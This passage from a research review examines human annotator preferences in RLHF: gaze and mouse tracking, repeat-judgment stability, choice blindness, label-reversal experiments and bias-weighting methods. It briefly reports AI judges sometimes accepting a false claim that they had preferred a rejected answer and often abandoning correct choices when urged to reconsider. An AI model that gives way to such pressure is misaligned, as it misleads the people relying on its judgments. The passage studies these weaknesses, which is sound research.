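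The 64% accuracy is probably too high. The researchers picked the 50 most useful features using all the data, including the comparisons they later tested the forest on. With every feature left in, its accuracy was 61%, so the improvement over text alone is more likely about 5 points. Mouse movements may also have revealed some choices directly, because several features cover the whole session, including when people marked their preference.

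Mouse data improved accuracy more than gaze data did. Accuracy fell from 64% to 61% without mouse data and to 63% without gaze data. Workers had to scroll through long answers with the mouse, so its position followed their reading, whereas webcam estimates of gaze are imprecise.

Chang and colleagues then used each reward model's predictions to train eight small language models, and had GPT-4.1 mini score their answers from 1 to 10. Training on predictions from mouse data alone raised the average score by 0.35 points, compared with 0.19 when gaze data was added. Text-based predictions raised it by 0.12, and the workers' own stated preferences by 0.11. Guesses about people's preferences seem unlikely to be better training data than the preferences themselves. Much of the difference may come from the training procedure, which gave more weight to confident predictions but could not do this for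 stated preferences because they came without a confidence level.

None of this tests a model of deliberation. The forest uses reading time like any other feature, whatever the causal relationship between reading and liking. Workers read the left answer faster than the right one, so a reward model built on reading time may treat a layout effect as a preference. Rewarding answers that hold people's attention could also encourage padding, although in this experiment the trained models' answers became shorter.

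### Gaze predicted from the text

A reward model has to score new answers that nobody has read, so no measured gaze is available for them. In *Seeing Eye to AI*, Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues (2024) instead gave the reward model synthetic gaze along with the text. They generated it with existing networks, trained on recordings of people reading, that predict how long a reader will look at each word. With one version of Llama 3 as the reward model, accuracy rose from 65.9% to 70.2% on one set of human preferences and from 54.7% to 62.3% on another. The test sets were small, so these gains amount to about 18 and 28 more correct predictions.

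The network computes synthetic gaze from the text alone, so the gaze does not depend on which answer an annotator preferred, how they decided, or how long they hesitated. It may help by pointing the reward model to words that readers find difficult or important, which would be hard to learn from about 6,000 comparisons. The added network layers might also account for some of the gain, since the baseline lacked both the layers and the gaze.

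Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) made the synthetic gaze more realistic in *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling*. Readers take in some of the words around the one they are looking at, and in English they see more to the right than to the left. The researchers therefore spread each word's predicted reading time over its neighbors and let training determine how far. With the same version of Llama 3, accuracy on the first set of preferences rose from 68.4% to 74.7%. The baseline also used synthetic gaze but without the spreading, so the experiment does not show how much gaze adds to text.

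The learned spread usually extended further to the right and resembled the one in OB1-reader, a cognitive model of reading. But in a test with another version of Llama 3, a symmetric spread scored 74.2%, nearly as high as the learned spread's 74.8%. Even a perfect match with OB1-reader would support a theory of how people read, whereas process models of choice concern what happens after reading.

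### What the tracking costs

Synthetic gaze requires no observation of users or annotators, which Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues consider an advantage. Measuring response times requires only two timestamps per judgment, but ResponseRank also requires a record of which judgments came from the same person. The resulting log also shows how fast each person works. Annotators who expect their employer to monitor their speed may hurry, which would make the times unreliable as a measure of preference strength.

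Mouse tracking is more intrusive, and a website can do it without visible sign. Webcam tracking needs a camera pointed at the person throughout. Chang and colleagues obtained consent, stored no video and removed the workers' identifiers, but they warn that their results might encourage companies to track people without asking. Their reward model takes the signals as input, so it would also need new recordings for every new round of answers. In their training experiment, adding gaze data reduced the benefit of the mouse data, so developers so far have little reason to ask annotators to turn on a camera.

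## How stable annotators' judgments are and what can correct them

Timers and eye trackers add detail about a single judgment. Asking for the same judgment twice is simpler and directly shows how much an answer depends on the occasion. Researchers have also secretly swapped people's choices, reworded the material and asked for scores instead of comparisons. People's answers change a lot, but some of that change is random error that the noisy-rational model already allows for.

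### Asking again after three days

For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten people repeated comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer both times in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). The rate was 74% when they had first called an answer "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better", but a gap of this size could be chance with so few comparisons.

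A repeat rate of 68% is compatible with quite stable preferences. Suppose someone prefers answer A and picks it 80% of the time. They pick A twice with probability 0.64 and B twice with probability 0.04, so they repeat their choice 68% of the time. A Bradley–Terry model with a fixed, scaled reward difference of about 1.4 predicts this rate. The participants could also answer "about the same" the second time, which counted as a failure to repeat, so some of the other 32% may not have been reversals.

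Random errors in annotators' judgments make training data less efficient, but they don't push the rewards in any particular direction. A lasting bias skews the rewards, and asking annotators to repeat their comparisons can't detect it, because someone who always picks the longer answer will make the same choice each time.

Judgments that leave less room for taste may be more stable. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) had people rate how similar two answers were on a five-point scale, and later repeated some pairs in the opposite order. Annotators gave exactly the same rating for overall similarity in 16 of 24 repeats and for similarity of meaning in 19 of 24, and no rating moved by more than one point. Repeating an exact rating is harder than preferring the same side twice, so these annotators were probably more consistent than the 68% group. However, 24 repeats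 is a small sample.

### Swapping the choice

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether annotators notice when someone changes their choice. Fifty crowdworkers each compared 20 pairs of short chatbot answers. After four comparisons, Wu showed them the answer they had rejected on the next page, labeled as their selection, and asked them to justify the choice. They objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%. Psychologists call the failure to notice such a swap choice blindness. In the original experiment (Johansson et al., 2005), people noticed 13% of swaps between photographs of faces.

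One of Wu's participants had chosen an answer explaining how the planet Venus came to be associated with Lucifer. The swapped answer said that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

The 9% probably understates how many swaps people noticed. Participants saw only one answer and could not check it against the other. Only an explicit objection counted as detection, so a worker who suspected a glitch and carried on counted as fooled. Eleven participants objected to at least one swap, and another nine never objected but described the trick in a questionnaire afterward.

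A missed swap also doesn't prove that the first choice was arbitrary, because people can choose for good reasons and then forget which answer they chose. In 69 of the 200 justifications, people gave reasons that fitted the answer they had originally chosen, even though the other one was on the screen. Another 42 fitted the substitute, and 71 were too vague to assign. Among unnoticed swaps with a specific justification, 62% of the reasons therefore matched the original choice. AI raters did most of this sorting, so the exact split is uncertain.

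In ordinary annotation, the software stores the answer the person clicked and nobody swaps it, so Wu's 91% does not measure the error rate of training labels. It is better evidence against relying on written justifications, since people can give a plausible justification for an answer they rejected.

AI judges had a related weakness. Wu told fifteen models, the newest from 2025, that they had preferred the answer they had just rejected. Nine almost never accepted this, and the other six accepted it 4% to 33% of the time. Models accepted the false claim more often when their first preference was weak by Wu's measure. When Wu instead told models correctly what they had chosen and urged them to reconsider, the typical model changed its choice 91% of the time.

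#### What wrong labels do to a reward model

Wu then reversed some of the labels in a public set of about 160,000 comparisons and trained two small reward models on the altered data. With random reversals, the average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers halved when 16% of labels were reversed for one model, and when 33% were reversed for the other. Wu treats this as a loss of half the signal.

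But a reward model should learn a smaller gap from noisier labels. If people choose A 88% of the time, the scaled difference in reward is 2. Reversing a random 20% of their choices lowers the rate to 73% and the difference to 1, but A still has the higher reward. In effect, the reversals have lowered β. The smaller model's accuracy on new comparisons fell by only 2.5 percentage points with 20% of labels reversed, and by 4.5 points with 30%.

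Reversing the labels on pairs with close scores did more damage than reversing labels at random. Wu reversed either the 30% of pairs with the largest score gaps or the 30% with the smallest. Reversing the pairs with the largest gaps changed which answer the smaller model preferred in 23% of test comparisons, about as many as reversing a random 30%. Reversing the pairs with the smallest gaps changed the preferred answer in 40%, nearly as many as reversing a random half of all labels, which removes all information from the labels.

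This is a warning about biases that affect close comparisons. It is less accurate as a guide to the effect of indecision, because Wu reversed every label in the close group, while annotators choosing at random would reverse only about half. In addition, the evidence that close pairs are most vulnerable to swaps comes from the AI judges, not the human participants.

A developer might not notice that bad labels have ruined a reward model. Wu used reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers. When half of a model's training labels had been reversed, its picks were no better than random ones, as measured by a reward model trained on the original labels. But the scores it gave its own picks kept rising as the number of answers to choose from grew.

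### Inconsistent scores

In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for inconsistencies in existing data, including PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot answers. One annotator scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. When the same person scored nearly identical items, 20% of pairs differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale.

The other dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful requests to an AI are. When the same annotator rated two requests that meant the same thing in different words, the ratings differed by more than 15 points in 29% of pairs and by more than 30 points in 17%. One annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a paraphrase of it.

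The researchers argue that such answers need different treatment depending on their cause. Someone with no opinion about a greeting may type any number. Someone asked whether a neutral reply about a celebrity is good may value balance one day and directness another, which fits Slovic's view that people construct preferences when asked. Of 44 inconsistent scores of identical material, the researchers attributed 25 to the absence of any real preference and 14 to preferences constructed on the spot. These counts cover only inconsistent cases, so they don't measure how common either problem is in the whole dataset.

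The more consistent half of PluriHarms annotators rated requests about 13 points more harmful on average than the other half did. Removing inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests.

That doesn't make the new verdicts more accurate. The scale stops at 100, so someone who rates every request between 90 and 100 can't be inconsistent by 15 points, while someone who uses the middle of the scale can. Filtering may therefore remove people with moderate views as well as careless ones. Removing annotators at random would also flip some close majorities, so inconsistency may not explain all of the 18.6%. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves reward models. They also point out that consistency checks miss annotators who always apply their own meaning of a word, such as reading "helpful" as "informative".

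### Ratings against comparisons

Ratings and comparisons can also disagree, like the prices and choices in experiments on preference reversals. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected ratings from 1 to 7 for single answers and separate comparisons of the same answers. For 58% of 500 pairs, the human ratings implied a different verdict from the comparison. The figure was 59% with GPT-3.5 as the judge.

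Much of this disagreement is milder than a reversal. "Equal" was one of three possible verdicts, so if someone gave both answers a 7 but picked one when comparing them, that counted as a disagreement, and human annotators gave many 7s. Annotators also disagreed with each other when asked the same question. A fourth annotator's comparisons matched the verdict of three others only 63% of the time, even with half credit when just one side said "equal". The 58% therefore reflects ties and ordinary noise as well as the effect of changing the question.

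Some of the inconsistency did seem to come from how people were asked for their judgments. In the examples that Bansal and colleagues examined, people gave higher ratings to answers packed with information but favored accuracy when comparing answers. The question also affected which training method looked better. The researchers trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's comparisons and another on its ratings, then used each to select answers. When people judged the results by comparing them, the comparison-trained model improved the win rate by 11 percentage points and the rating-trained model by 5. When people gave ratings, the improvements were 4 and 5 points.

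Comparing answers can be less reliable than scoring them separately. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) added irrelevant features, such as an assertive tone, to answers that AI judges then evaluated. The features flipped 35% of the judges' comparisons but only 9% of their separate scores. Scores may have been more stable partly because they are coarse, since giving two answers the same score can hide a small bias or a small real difference between them.

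### Giving suspect judgments less weight

If developers know which judgments are likely to be biased, they can tell the reward model to trust those less. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, did this by giving every comparison its own β. An AI judge reads the prompt, both answers and the person's choice, and estimates the probability D that a cognitive bias influenced the choice. The program then sets

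β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k·(θ − D)))

where θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half, and k sets how sharply it falls. With θ = 0.5 and k = 10, a D of 0.28 gives a β of 0.9 and a D of 0.72 gives a β of 0.1.

Suppose three annotators choose an answer because of a bias and a fourth chooses the unbiased answer. With a β of 1 for everyone, the reward model puts the biased answer ahead by ln 3, or about 1.1. If the three biased choices get a β of 0.1 and the other gets 0.9, the best fit puts the unbiased answer ahead by about 1.7. Lowering β to 0.1 for everyone would make the error worse, increasing the biased answer's lead to about 11, because only a large difference in reward could explain why such unreliable people mostly agreed.

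D depends on the choice as well as the question. In a problem by Tversky and Kahneman, people read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate, and most judge it more likely that she is a feminist bank teller than that she is a bank teller, which cannot be true. A method that discounted every answer to this question would also discount the correct ones.

The researchers tested the method on questions designed to elicit about 30 biases, using simulated labels that favored the biased answer three to one. A language model tuned with varying β gave the correct answer 68% of the time, up from 42% before tuning. When tuned with any fixed β they tried, the model was correct less than 2% of the time. A test of truthfulness on other questions showed no significant loss.

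These results depend on how accurately the judge detects each bias. Compared with a fixed β, the method improved correct answers by over 80 percentage points for the 21 biases that the judge detected with more than 85% accuracy, but by at most one point for the four that it detected at close to chance. The researchers also used questions with known answers to choose k and θ, and to reverse the judge's verdicts on biases that it consistently got backwards. Developers will rarely have such answers when annotators judge advice or style.

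Lowering β also treats a bias as noise, though a bias pushes choices in one direction. If every annotator prefers an answer for its confident tone, the reward model will still favor that answer however low β is. Correcting this would require subtracting the effect of tone, as with the defaults in Xing's attention-limited model.

Horter and colleagues acknowledge a risk of paternalism in letting an AI decide which preferences people don't really hold. They defend the practice for biases that psychologists have studied for decades. Their defense is convincing for the Linda problem, where the popular answer breaks a law of probability, but less convincing for a preference between two essays.

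#### Finding careless users

Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, estimate carelessness from the choices themselves, with no judge of individual answers. Chatbot users sometimes see two answers to their question and pick one. Cai and Li have a stronger model write one answer and a weaker model the other. If an attentive user would prefer the stronger model with probability μ, they assume that a user with attentiveness η does so with probability

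1/2 + η·(μ − 1/2)

A user who clicks at random has η = 0. Someone who picks the stronger model 60% of the time could be fully attentive with μ = 0.6, or mostly careless, with η = 0.2 and μ = 1. Both cases produce the same 60% rate, so Cai and Li suggest estimating μ from a few dozen expert judgments. They then train only on attentive users' choices, which improved the language models in their experiments.

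Classifying a user takes many choices. With μ = 0.7, an attentive user would pick the stronger model about 14 times in 20 and a random clicker about 10 times, and both numbers typically vary by about two. The method would also label an attentive user careless if they preferred the weaker model's style.

### Changing how people answer

Developers can also keep the assumed model and influence people to fit it. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried this with clips of a delivery van in a grid game. The usual assumption is that people compare the total reward collected in each clip. A rival assumption is that they compare regret, or how far the decisions in each clip fell short of the best available. Someone who buys a lottery ticket and wins has a high total reward, but buying the ticket was a poor decision.

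Everyone first learned how the game awarded points. The researchers then showed people each clip's point total or regret, trained them to calculate one of these, or changed the question from "Which path do you prefer?" to one about immediate outcomes or good decision-making. They checked whether people's choices fitted the intended model better than a control group's did, and whether a program based on this model more often learned a reward that led to good play.

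| Intervention | Intended model | Choices fitted better? | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the numbers | Total reward | Yes | Better |
| Displaying the numbers | Regret | Yes | Better |
| Training, same game | Total reward | Yes | Worse |
| Training, same game | Regret | Yes | Better |
| Training, then a new game | Total reward | Yes | Better |
| Training, then a new game | Regret | No | Better |
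| New question | Total reward | Slightly | Better |
| New question | Regret | Not significantly | Better |

The test of displaying numbers had about 40 people per group, while the other tests had nine or ten. Displaying the numbers requires the true reward, which developers don't have. In a further test with random events in the game, neither new question had a significant effect on fit to its intended model, and one of them moved people toward a different model.

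Training people to compare the total reward of each clip made their choices fit the assumed model but led to worse learned reward functions. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the limits of what can be inferred from comparing totals. For example, adding 1 to the reward for every move changes no comparison between clips of equal length, but it can make driving around forever more attractive than finishing the delivery. Choices between such clips can't distinguish the two reward functions, even if they fit the model perfectly.

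Changing the preference model may be easier than training people to fit it. In the new game, untrained people's choices fitted the regret model better than trained people's choices fitted the total-reward model. For chatbots, the two models differ little when annotators judge single answers, but the difference could matter when they compare long conversations or an agent's work on a task.

### What annotators believe about the AI

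Two annotators with the same values can disagree because they expect different things from the AI. Suppose both value the time saved by overtaking a slow car at 2 and a crash at −100. An annotator who thinks a self-driving car would crash in 1% of such maneuvers values overtaking at 1. One who puts the risk at 5% values it at −3 and prefers the clip in which the car waits. A program that ignored their beliefs would infer that the second annotator cares less about time or more about crashes.

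*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) adds annotators' beliefs about how the AI will behave to the regret model. In this version, people judge each action by how well it would turn out if the AI then behaved as they expect, instead of perfectly. For a simple setting with noiseless preferences, Dandekar and colleagues prove that if an annotator misjudges the value of one action by δ, the trained agent loses at most δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9 and an error of 1, the loss could reach 10.

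In a simulation, an agent crossed a grid near a cliff while annotators assumed different rates of random error in its moves. When the agent made no random errors, its average return was 7.9 with annotators who assumed none and between 1.7 and 3.5 with those who expected some. When half of its moves were random, its average return was -7.4 with annotators who knew this and -8.5 with annotators who assumed perfect control, because the preferences of the latter led it too close to the edge. Correct beliefs gave the best result at three of the four error rates, but at the fourth, 10%, the agent did better with annotators who expected no errors.

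The researchers also changed real people's beliefs. One group watched a video of a simulated car driving well, another watched the car drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. All three groups then compared the same kinds of clips, with each pair showing a faster drive and a more cautious one. People who had seen the crash preferred caution more than those who had seen good driving. A randomly chosen person from the crash group would lean more toward caution than one from the good-driving group about 65% of the time. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. The analysis covered 46 people per group and used only the answers they gave with extreme confidence.

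Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing annotators representative examples of what the current AI does. They distinguish this from manipulation, such as hiding the AI's failures to get a desired label. Accurate examples give annotators better information and let them reconsider, whereas lowering β requires someone to decide which preferences are mistaken.

### Whether a process model would do better

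None of these experiments compared its remedy with a model of deliberation, so any ranking is partly a guess. These models seem most useful for separating close choices from clear ones. Konovalov and Krajbich found that response times help predict whether people will repeat a choice, so timing annotators could replace some repeat sessions if the recorded times were much cleaner than those in MultiPref.

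A low β would mostly discard the information in a biased choice, but a process model could use it, as Chan and colleagues' program did when it was given an exact model of a demonstrator's short-sightedness. However, the drift-diffusion model doesn't explain why a detailed story about Linda seems more likely than a simpler one, so someone would still have to decide that this is an error. Horter and colleagues' AI judge makes the same kind of decision without a theory of how the error arises. For mistaken beliefs about an AI, informing annotators is probably easier than inferring what they believe from their choices.

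Interface changes raise a different problem because they might alter what people want as well as how they report it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues intend to change only the reports, but their experiment can't confirm that they succeeded, because participants were scoring a game by rules they had just learned and their own values played little part. Wu cites experiments in which people who didn't notice that their answers had been swapped later favored the face they had supposedly chosen, or changed how they intended to vote. Being led to give an answer can evidently affect later preferences.

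To test whether training changes annotators' preferences or only how they report them, researchers could train a random half of a group and, some weeks later, ask everyone to make a choice unrelated to annotation, such as which of two answers to their own question they would like to keep. If the trained and untrained halves chose differently, the training would have changed more than their reports. If they chose alike, developers would have better reason to treat the trained annotators' answers as a clearer record of the same preferences.
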